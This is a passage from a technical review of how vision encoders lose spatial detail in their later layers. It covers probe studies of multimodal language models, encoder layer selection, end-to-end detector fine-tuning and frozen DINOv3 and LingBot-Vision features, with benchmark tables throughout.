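Two-way attention hardly affected the CLIP model's answers on nine question-answering benchmarks. SigLIP's results were mixed, and most of DINOv2's fell slightly. Segmentation quality also does not predict answer quality well. The DINOv2 model had the best patch tokens of the three by mIoU but scored only 14.0 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, against 46.9 for CLIP.

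### Language models against their own encoders

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about the language layers. They examined the value vectors of the image tokens, which the words of an answer collect when they attend to the image. They tested all four sets of values in each of the 28 language layers of their main model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, and reported the best set.

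The table gives the scores they report on each task for the image tokens just after the adapter, the best value vectors inside the language model, and the original SigLIP encoder before multimodal training. Higher is better for every score.

| Task | How the features give an answer | After the adapter | Best values in the language model | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground segmentation (Pascal-5i) | Linear classifier trained on five examples | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
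| Co-segmentation (MSRC) | Clustering across images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Semantic segmentation (ImageNet-S) | Similarity to the class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Referring segmentation (RefCOCO) | Similarity to the phrase | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching object parts (SPair-71K) | Nearest neighbour | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Tracking (DAVIS) | Nearest neighbour | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The language model improved on its input in all six tasks, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. It did better than the original encoder on referring segmentation, matching and tracking, but worse on three other kinds of segmentation, even though its score was the best of 112 candidates.

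The image tokens after the adapter were worse than the original encoder's everywhere. Liu, Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the multimodal training, which also changed the encoder's weights in LLaVA-OneVision. But they measured the tokens after the adapter, so the comparison combines the effects of the retrained encoder and the adapter. Wu and colleagues found a 7.3-point drop at the adapter with a frozen SigLIP, which suggests the adapter could be responsible for much of the loss.

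The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that a language model with one-way attention segments worse than the SigLIP encoder it started from, and that segmentation peaks in the middle layers (layer 12 of 32 in one case, around layers 14 to 18 of 28 in the other) and then declines. The clear gain over the encoder was found with CLIP. Liu, Kamath and colleagues gave no segmentation scores for CLIP on its own, so their results neither confirm nor contradict that gain.

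The measures also depend on different properties of the features. Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe on thousands of labelled images, and such a probe can use any class information that attention has spread between patches. Clustering and five-example classifiers rely on the dominant directions in the features, which in a language model may carry information that has little to do with object outlines. Comparing features with a phrase favours the language model because it was trained on phrases.

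The late decline in Liu, Kamath and colleagues' curves may hurt the model's performance. They found sets of image keys that barely changed from one image to another, mostly in the first eight layers and the last ten. Blocking the text's attention to these sets in the last ten layers raised the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking the same number of sets that did vary with the image lowered the score from 78.1 to 77.4, and blocking a random selection gave 78.6. Blocking the unvarying sets in the early layers cut the score to 65.1, so these keys are evidently useful there.

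Liu, Kamath and colleagues compare these keys with the global tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in encoders. The two are only loosely similar, because global tokens differ from image to image, while these keys are nearly the same for every image. The experiment shows that attending to the keys late in the network makes the answers worse, but it does not show what the keys contain.

### Good probes and poor answers

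*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of multimodal models with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six tasks, including depth estimation and matching points between images. The encoders did well, but the full models often answered at close to chance level.

They tested three explanations:

- **Degraded features.** Probes on the image tokens at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the information needed for these tasks was still available throughout the model.
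- **Unsuitable prompts.** Training one, five or ten extra vectors to put in front of the prompt helped a little, and the benefit levelled off after one to five.
- **The language model's use of the features.** Fine-tuning the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately showed that the language model had by far the most to gain.

This result rests on different evidence from that of Liu, Kamath and colleagues. Tokens can lose a few mIoU points inside the model and still let a simple probe answer multiple-choice questions. The final answer can also be wrong for another reason, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues found too. In a task on art style, the model chose the right one of two images 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Averaging its value vectors over each image and picking the more similar image was right about 81% of the time.

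Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such cases are by training probes to detect whether a model's layers held the evidence for a target object and its colour, material or shape. When the evidence was there and the answer was still wrong, they counted the error as a failure to use it. Such failures made up an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% to allow for imperfect probes. A coarse token can carry colour and shape, so these figures are weak evidence about thin structures or exact boundaries.

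The models may fail partly because they translate what is in the image into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that they are much better at comparing things that have names than things that do not, although probes find enough detail in the features for both. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. Fine-tuning it directly on the matching task worked even better and made it less dependent on names.

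### Slant from texture

Most of these tasks involve recognisable objects, where a language model can draw on what it learned from text. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) used images without objects. Each shows two flat surfaces covered in random dots, which meet at an edge like a ridge or a valley. The models had to state the angle of the surfaces, called the slant, and the only cue was how the dots become smaller and flatter.

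The answers of six families of open models all clustered at a few values, mostly 0° and ±45°, whatever the image showed, and the median error stayed above 40° for every style of prompt. To find out whether the geometry was missing from the features, Zhang and colleagues probed all 32 blocks of the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL-3B by averaging each image's patch tokens and fitting a regularised linear regression. They scored the probes by R², the share of variation in the true value that a probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

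| Stage | Slant, R² | Field of view, R² | Ridge or valley, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.329 | 0.474 | 0.690 |
| Best block (around 17 to 19) | 0.879 | 0.920 | 0.995 |
| Last block | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.96 |
| After the merger | 0.828 | 0.884 | 0.96 |

All three properties became easier to read up to the middle of the encoder and harder after that, as in many encoders tested alone. This model's adapter, a merger that combines each group of four neighbouring patches into one token, partly reversed the decline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining neighbours brings back local structure that the late blocks had spread out.

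By the data-processing inequality, the last block's tokens must still have contained the geometry, in a form that averaging and a linear probe did not recover. At least part of the late decline therefore occurs because the geometry becomes harder to read out.

Because the probe averages all tokens, it measures slant information for the image as a whole, not whether each token encodes its own location. An encoder could score well and still have poor tokens for segmentation. This may also explain why the adapter appears less harmful here than in the segmentation probes. For LLaVA-1.5, the slant R² was 0.905 at the best layer and 0.890 after the adapter.

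Chameleon-7B converts an image into discrete tokens and processes them together with the text in a single transformer, so it has no separate encoder with its own decline. The R² for slant stayed above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 30 but was 0.065 at layer 31, the last. At that layer, R² was 0.005 for field of view and 0.033 for slant measured at the centre of the image, and accuracy at telling ridges from valleys was 55%, close to chance.

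This is a far larger drop than in any image encoder with the same type of probe, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the language-output step discarding the geometry. But answer tokens attend to the image tokens as these enter layer 31, where the geometry is still present, so the collapse cannot cause wrong answers. It may happen because the last layer turns each token into a prediction of the next one. This is a clear case of a last layer specialised in the training objective, whose outputs can be poor without harming the system.

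The failure to state the slant has a different source. A single linear regression on the tokens entering the language model predicted slant with an average error of 10° to 15° in three models, and its predictions varied smoothly with the image. Zhang and colleagues disabled each of the 576 attention heads in the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B in turn and found that no single head was responsible for the clustering. Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled images cut the average error from 48.3° to 4.7°, although the answers still fell into finely spaced groups.

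*DepthLM* confirms on a larger task that training can overcome this kind of failure. Fine-tuning with text answers and a few labelled pixels per image made multimodal models as accurate as specialised depth models, without an added depth head or special loss. The main difficulties were indicating which pixel a question refers to and allowing for different cameras. The near-chance scores of 2025 therefore apply to the models as released and do not reflect a limit of their design.

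### Which encoder layer to pass on

If an encoder's last layers lose detail, a developer can feed the language model the output of an earlier layer. Bolya and colleagues tested this with PEcore G and a three-billion-parameter language model, training the adapter on the output of layer 41, 47 or 50. The table gives their results for each of four groups of tasks and the average over all four.

| Encoder layer | Average | Text in documents and charts | Captioning | Questions about images | Questions about videos |
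|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (last) | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |

Nearly all of the last layer's deficit came from reading documents and charts, where it scored 9.3 points below layer 47. Reading small print depends on exact local detail. The last layer was the best of the three on captioning, which is close to the encoder's pretraining task. On questions about ordinary photographs, the last layer and layer 47 gave almost the same result.

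Bolya and colleagues then trained the encoder itself for language tasks and named the result PE-lang. They removed the encoder's last three layers, attached an adapter to layer 47, and connected it to a Llama language model with three billion parameters. They first briefly trained only the adapter on a million image-text pairs, then fine-tuned all the weights on 70 million images, documents and videos with the next-token loss. They also randomly skipped parts of the encoder's layers during fine-tuning, which added 1.8 points in a smaller test. After training, they kept only the encoder.

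The last remaining layer of PE-lang was the best one in every group of tasks. With a new, larger Llama model, PE-lang scored 72.4 on document tasks and 71.3 on locating a described object, compared with 60.8 and 66.6 for the best layer of the original encoder, PEcore G. Since PE-lang outperformed even that layer, the fine-tuning did more than move existing features to the output. The training mix contained no examples of locating objects, which suggests that the gain in locating objects came from features PEcore G already had. The gains also carried over to a Qwen language model.

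The results of these tests also depend on the language model. AIMv2-3B scored 36.1 for locating objects when paired with Llama and 67.6 when paired with Qwen, so testing an encoder with only one language model can be very misleading.

Most open models in the LLaVA family use the second-to-last encoder layer by convention. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in two trained video models, one with a 27-layer SigLIP encoder and one with a 24-layer CLIP encoder, by swapping in features from other layers without retraining. On seven benchmarks for each model, another layer beat the default in 13 of 14 cases, but on average by only a little over one point. Picking the best of about 25 layers would produce some gain by chance alone.

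For SigLIP, the best layer was usually the last one, which is later than the default. This does not fit the idea that earlier layers are better for language models. The test also favours layers close to the default, because the adapter was trained on that layer's features. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training new models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on different CLIP layers. According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, it showed that middle or shallower layers can be more effective for certain tasks.

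Liu, Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to find good layers without running the whole model. For each encoder layer, their method takes 100 unlabelled images or videos from the task and works as follows:

1. Average the patch tokens of each image, subtract the mean over all images, and scale each result to length one.
2. Build the table of similarities between the 100 vectors and divide it by the sum of its diagonal. Its eigenvalues λ then add up to one.
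3. Compute −Σ λ log λ and divide by the largest value it could have.

The score closely resembles the effective rank in DSE, but it measures differences between images and not between patches.

With SigLIP, the layer with the highest score was the best one on all seven benchmarks. With CLIP, the top three layers included the best one on only two of seven. On a benchmark that asks where a person in a video is looking, the top choice scored 26.5 and the default layer 36.4. Scores for SigLIP mostly rise with depth, and always choosing the last layer would have been right on five of the seven benchmarks. The method can narrow the search, but the user still has to test the candidates.

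### Giving patches a target in words

Changing the encoder layer does not change the next-token loss. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that this loss is part of the problem because it affects image tokens only through text tokens' attention to them, and does not affect them at all in the last layer. The image tokens can therefore drift away from the content of their own patches as they pass through the language model.

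Their remedy builds on the logit lens, a method for inspecting language models. It multiplies a token's vector by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, and so gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Applied to all the image tokens, it yields a map of how strongly each patch points to a word such as "cat". The Logit Lens Loss trains this map against a box around the object:

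- loss = average of −log p(word) over patches inside the box + average of −log(1 − p(word)) over patches outside it

Here p(word) is the probability that the logit lens assigns to the word at a patch. The total loss is the next-token loss plus half of this loss, which acts only on the last layer. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", the method applies the loss to each of the main words separately. The model needs no new parts.

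The table shows the results of Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, who fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with seven billion parameters, with and without the extra loss. The segmentation score is the overlap between the thresholded word map and the described object on RefCOCO, and the pointing error is the median distance in pixels from an object's centre.

| Model and training | Segmentation (higher is better) | POPE accuracy, % (higher is better) | Pointing error (lower is better) | VQAv2 (higher is better) |
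|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, as released | 59.4 | 86.2 | 13.60 | 78.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, next-token loss | 61.2 | 90.0 | 12.95 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, both losses | 67.8 | 92.4 | 9.21 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, as released | 63.2 | 86.8 | 7.07 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, next-token loss | 65.1 | 90.5 | 6.95 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, both losses | 71.2 | 93.9 | 6.30 | 80.9 |

The segmentation gain is the least surprising, since the loss trains the same maps that the test evaluates. The pointing test is more informative because the model answers in text, and the images and object classes were new to it. Better patch tokens evidently helped the language model find objects. General question answering on VQAv2 hardly changed.

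The extra loss uses boxes that the next-token loss does not, so some of the gain may come from the additional labels rather than from where the loss is applied. A fairer control would train the model to write out the same boxes as text. Still, the fine-tuning changed only the adapter and the language model, so the location information it brought out must already have been in the encoder's tokens.

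## Detectors and segmenters trained end to end

Developers of detectors and segmenters often train the encoder together with the head instead of freezing it. On standard detection benchmarks, this removes most of the difference in scores between encoders with good and poor final tokens.

### One detector on many encoders

Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned eleven encoders for detection with the same Mask R-CNN head and 1,024-pixel images. They used the ViTDet setup from *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2022), which restricts attention in most layers to small windows so that an ordinary vision transformer can handle large images. The table gives box AP for eight of the encoders on COCO, which has 80 classes, and on LVIS, which has 1,203 classes, many with fewer than ten training examples.

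| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | Main pretraining | COCO box AP | LVIS box AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 0.3 | Contrastive | 54.0 | 45.0 |
| MetaCLIP-G | 1.8 | Contrastive | 53.2 | 45.1 |
| MAE-L | 0.3 | Reconstruction of hidden patches | 55.6 | 46.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.3 | Self-supervised, with patch loss | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 | Self-supervised, with patch loss | 57.2 | 51.5 |
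| SigLIP 2 g | 1.1 | Contrastive, captioning, late patch loss | 57.1 | 52.9 |
| PEcore G | 1.9 | Contrastive | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| PEspatial G | 1.9 | PEcore G after its spatial repair | 57.8 | 54.2 |

PEcore G and PEspatial G give the best estimate of how much of the loss survives end-to-end training, because PEspatial G is a repaired copy of PEcore G. With frozen last-layer features, the repair added 10.3 mIoU points on ADE20K. After full fine-tuning, it added 0.8 AP on COCO and 2.3 on LVIS. The LVIS comparison is cleaner because both encoders trained for 75 epochs, while on COCO PEcore G trained for 75 and PEspatial G for 36. LVIS also has fewer examples per class from which to relearn lost detail, which may explain the larger difference. Some of the gain could come from SAM, which supplied half of the repair's training target, rather than from recovered detail.

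The same encoders gave different results when Siméoni and colleagues tested them frozen, without fine-tuning. They used each model's last-layer tokens to locate objects with TokenCut and to match parts between different objects of the same class, such as the ears of two cats.

| Encoder | COCO box AP, fine-tuned | Images with an object located, frozen (%) | Object parts matched, frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
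| PEcore G | 57.0 | 14.2 | 23.1 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 57.1 | 20.5 | 42.6 |
| DINOv2-g | 57.2 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| PEspatial G | 57.8 | 51.2 | 49.6 |

The first three are within 0.2 AP of each other after fine-tuning, but with frozen features DINOv2-g locates an object almost four times as often as PEcore G. Frozen output features are therefore a poor predictor of detection performance after fine-tuning. The best frozen layer may be a better predictor, since PEcore G's best layer already matched DINOv2-g on detection, but this evidence comes from only one pair of encoders.

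Encoders still differ after fine-tuning. MetaCLIP-G has six times as many parameters as CLIP-L but scores 0.8 AP lower on COCO. PEcore G, which is also contrastive and about the same size as MetaCLIP-G, scores 3.8 AP higher. This fits the finding that Meta's changes to the contrastive recipe greatly improved the middle layers. However, the setup also favoured PEcore G, which used attention windows of 32 by 32 tokens, compared with 14 by 14 for MetaCLIP-G, and was pretrained on larger images.

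### What fine-tuning rebuilds

The fine-tuning recipe may explain why the loss shrinks so much. For the largest encoders, Bolya and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.9 for each layer further from the output. In PEcore G, layer 40 therefore trains at about a third of the last layer's rate, and the first layer at less than 1%. Training mostly changes the late layers and leaves the earlier ones close to their pretrained state. The middle layers still hold the spatial detail, and the detection objective, which depends on the position of every box, pushes the late layers to pass it on.

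A detector can also learn a great deal from COCO alone. Li and colleagues trained the same ViTDet detector from different starting points for up to 100 epochs:

| Starting weights | ViT-B, COCO box AP | ViT-L, COCO box AP |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet-1k labels | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| Trained on ImageNet-21k labels | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| MAE on ImageNet-1k, without labels | 51.2 | 54.6 |

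The best pretraining improved a ViT-L by only 4.6 points over random initialization, so fine-tuned scores can differ little between encoders. Pretraining on image labels added almost nothing. Fine-tuning can evidently repair an encoder's late layers, but it does not make up for pretraining in which the network learned little about local structure.

Li and colleagues also varied which blocks of a ViT-L could attend across the whole image. With windowed attention in every block, the detector scored 52.9 AP. Making four blocks global at the start of the network did not change the score, while four at the end raised it to 54.3 and four spread evenly raised it to 54.6. Global attention in the last layers is therefore useful when the training loss depends on location.

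Fine-tuning takes a lot of memory and compute. Training a ViT-L detector with four global blocks took about 20 GB of memory per image. Using global attention in all 24 blocks would have needed about 49 GB. A workaround for the memory limit slowed training by a factor of 2.2, and the additional global attention improved accuracy by 0.5 AP. Bolya and colleagues found that encoders with billions of parameters overfitted COCO on the usual 100-epoch schedule, so they had to tune the settings for each model. A fine-tuned encoder also serves only the task it was trained for, whereas several heads can share one pass through a frozen encoder.

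### Heads that draw on several layers

A head can avoid a poor last layer by taking tokens from earlier ones as well. The best-known design is DPT, from *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun, 2021). For a 24-layer encoder it works as follows:

1. Take the tokens from layers 5, 12, 18 and 24, and combine each patch token with the class token from the same layer.
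2. Put the tokens of each layer back in their positions on the image grid.
3. Resize the four grids, so that the earliest layer has the finest grid and the last layer the coarsest.
4. Starting from the coarsest, merge the grids one after another with small convolutional blocks, doubling the resolution each time.

A head that reads several layers can take a boundary from layer 12 and the meaning from layer 24, even if the last layer has lost that boundary. A benchmark that uses such a head therefore hides much of the loss. Bolya and colleagues avoided this in their depth tests with a frozen backbone by giving the DPT head only one layer at a time, so PEcore G's decline still showed up.

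When the encoder is trained too, it matters much less which of its layers supply features to the decoder. Ranftl and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer ViT-B for depth estimation, taking features from three sets of layers. The average relative error was 0.0822 with layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, 0.0831 with layers 6, 8, 10 and 12, and 0.0828 with the last four. They recommend mixing shallow and deep layers, but the gain is about 1%, and on one of the three datasets the last four layers did best.

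Feature pyramids give a similar result. A pyramid gives the detector grids of several resolutions so that it can find both small and large objects. The standard version for convolutional networks takes each grid from a different stage of the network. Li and colleagues imitated this by dividing a plain transformer into four stages, and compared it with a simple pyramid that resizes only the last layer's output. With a ViT-L, both raised box AP from 51.2 without a pyramid to about 54.5. With a ViT-B, the simple pyramid was 0.9 points better than the four-stage one. ViTDet therefore uses only the last layer. The encoders in this comparison were pretrained with MAE, which has no image-level loss, so an encoder like PEcore G might benefit more from the earlier stages.

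Taking features from four evenly spaced layers of a frozen encoder has become common. *Lesion Detection in CT with Frozen Self-Distilled Features* (2026) concatenates each patch's tokens from blocks 6, 12, 18 and 24 into a 4,096-dimensional vector, to combine texture from the middle layers with semantic information from the last. *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (2026) uses the same four blocks of DINOv3-L.

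Extra layers do not always help. Siméoni and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3-L in VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from several photographs. Using four layers worked better than using only the last one with DINOv3 but not with DINOv2, which is consistent with other evidence that DINOv3-L has the weaker last layer. *WALDO* (2026) searches cluttered scenes for an object shown in one example image. Without any training, matching with DINOv3's last block put the top-ranked point in the right place for 61 to 65% of the objects present, compared with 14.5% for block 8. PEspatial was the only encoder whose block 8 matched as well as its last block, and averaging four of its blocks improved matching further. But a trained head that received all four did worse, perhaps because it had too little data to learn how to combine them.

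### Frozen DINOv3 with a large decoder

Siméoni and colleagues built full systems on the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 and compared them with the best fine-tuned systems. All their heads take the outputs of layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 40-layer encoder. The table gives scores for a single prediction per image, then scores averaged over several image sizes where they reported them.

| Task | System | Trained parameters | Score |
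|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection, box AP | DINOv3, frozen | 100 million | 65.6 / 66.1 |
| COCO detection, box AP | PEspatial G, fine-tuned | 2 billion | 65.3 / 66.0 |
| ADE20K segmentation, mIoU | DINOv3, frozen | 927 million | 62.6 / 63.0 |
| ADE20K segmentation, mIoU | ONE-PEACE, fine-tuned | 2.2 billion | 62.0 / 63.0 |
| NYUv2 relative depth error, % (lower is better) | DINOv3, frozen | – | 4.3 |
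| NYUv2 relative depth error, % (lower is better) | Depth Anything V2, fine-tuned | – | 4.4 |

The frozen encoder matched the fine-tuned systems on all three tasks. The detector also outscored PEspatial G, 66.4 to 64.0, on COCO-O, which shows COCO's classes in unusual conditions. Siméoni and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector benefits from the encoder's robustness.

The detection system splits each image into nine windows and encodes them separately, then encodes a reduced copy of the whole image and joins the results. Each image therefore takes ten passes through a 7-billion-parameter network, so the system saves computation only during training. The segmentation head is larger than many encoders. A linear layer on DINOv3's last layer scores 55.9 on ADE20K, so the large head, the extra layers and the additional training data together add 6.7 points.

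These systems show that a frozen encoder can support the best dense prediction when the decoder has access to several depths, but they leave open whether the last layer is sufficient, because Siméoni and colleagues did not report results for the same decoders using that layer alone. DINOv3 was also trained with Gram anchoring and is more than three times the size of the competing encoders.

At this level, the detector and its training data matter more than repairing the encoder. PEspatial G's score rose from 57.8 AP with Mask R-CNN to 65.2 AP with a newer detector, larger images and pretraining on Objects365, a bigger detection dataset. The spatial repair had added 0.8 AP.

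### LingBot-Vision and the state of frozen features

In July 2026 the company Robbyant released LingBot-Vision, a 1.1-billion-parameter encoder that Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*. It adds a geometric target to the usual self-supervised losses:

1. For each pixel, the teacher predicts the distance and direction to the nearest line segment in the image, and two angles that locate the segment's ends.
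2. The method assembles these predictions into line segments and discards those that could easily have arisen by chance.
3. Every patch that a remaining segment crosses joins the randomly hidden patches.
4. The student reproduces the teacher's output at all hidden patches, as in iBOT, and at the boundary patches it must also predict the distances and angles.

With a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1k, the geometric target lowered depth error on NYUv2 from 0.474 to 0.446. Hiding the boundary patches without the geometric target raised the error to 0.481, so the gain came from the target. Classification did not get worse.

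The comparison below trains one linear layer on frozen last-layer tokens for every task except tracking, which needs no training. V-JEPA 2.1 is an encoder that learns from video.

| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | NYUv2 depth RMSE (lower is better) | KITTI depth RMSE (lower is better) | ADE20K mIoU | VOC mIoU | DAVIS tracking, J&F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-Vision | 1.1 | 0.296 | 2.552 | 53.5 | 87.5 | 70.0 |
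| DINOv3 7B | 7 | 0.309 | 2.346 | 55.9 | 86.6 | 71.1 |
| DINOv3 H+ | 0.8 | 0.352 | 2.635 | 54.8 | 85.8 | 71.1 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 G | 2 | 0.307 | 2.461 | 47.9 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 1 | 0.494 | 3.273 | 42.7 | 72.7 | 56.1 |

LingBot-Vision leads on indoor depth and VOC, and the largest DINOv3 leads on the rest. SigLIP 2, which learned mainly from captions, is far behind on every measure. Fu and colleagues trained on less than a third as many samples as DINOv3, but they collected much of their data by searching for images similar to those in several of these benchmarks.

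LingBot-Vision still went through a Gram anchoring stage, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether it needed one. They also did not report scores for earlier layers, so the gap between its best and last layers is unknown. They used the encoder as the starting point for a system that completes depth maps, and they report that the encoder's advantage grew with the amount of training data. This suggests that fine-tuning does not always erase differences between encoders.

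### Who the loss still affects

The loss of spatial detail mostly affects users who keep the encoder frozen. Some have too few labelled images to retrain a billion parameters, and others need one encoder for several tasks. A head that takes features from several layers recovers much of the detail but requires more training.

Users who compare patches directly from the final output have no such head. Finding objects without labels, matching parts and tracking all work this way, and the last layer of PEcore G does worst on these tasks. These users can take tokens from an earlier layer or switch to an encoder with better final tokens, such as PEspatial, DINOv3 or LingBot-Vision.

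Labelling patches by text is the hardest case, because Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on a fixed list of classes can stop its image features from matching the text for other classes. Siméoni and colleagues instead kept DINOv3-L frozen and trained a new text encoder to fit it, comparing each caption with the class token joined to the average of the patch tokens. This outperformed the same approach with DINOv2 on every benchmark they tried. The large trained decoder on frozen DINOv3 segments ADE20K far better than any edited CLIP, but it can label only the classes in its training set.
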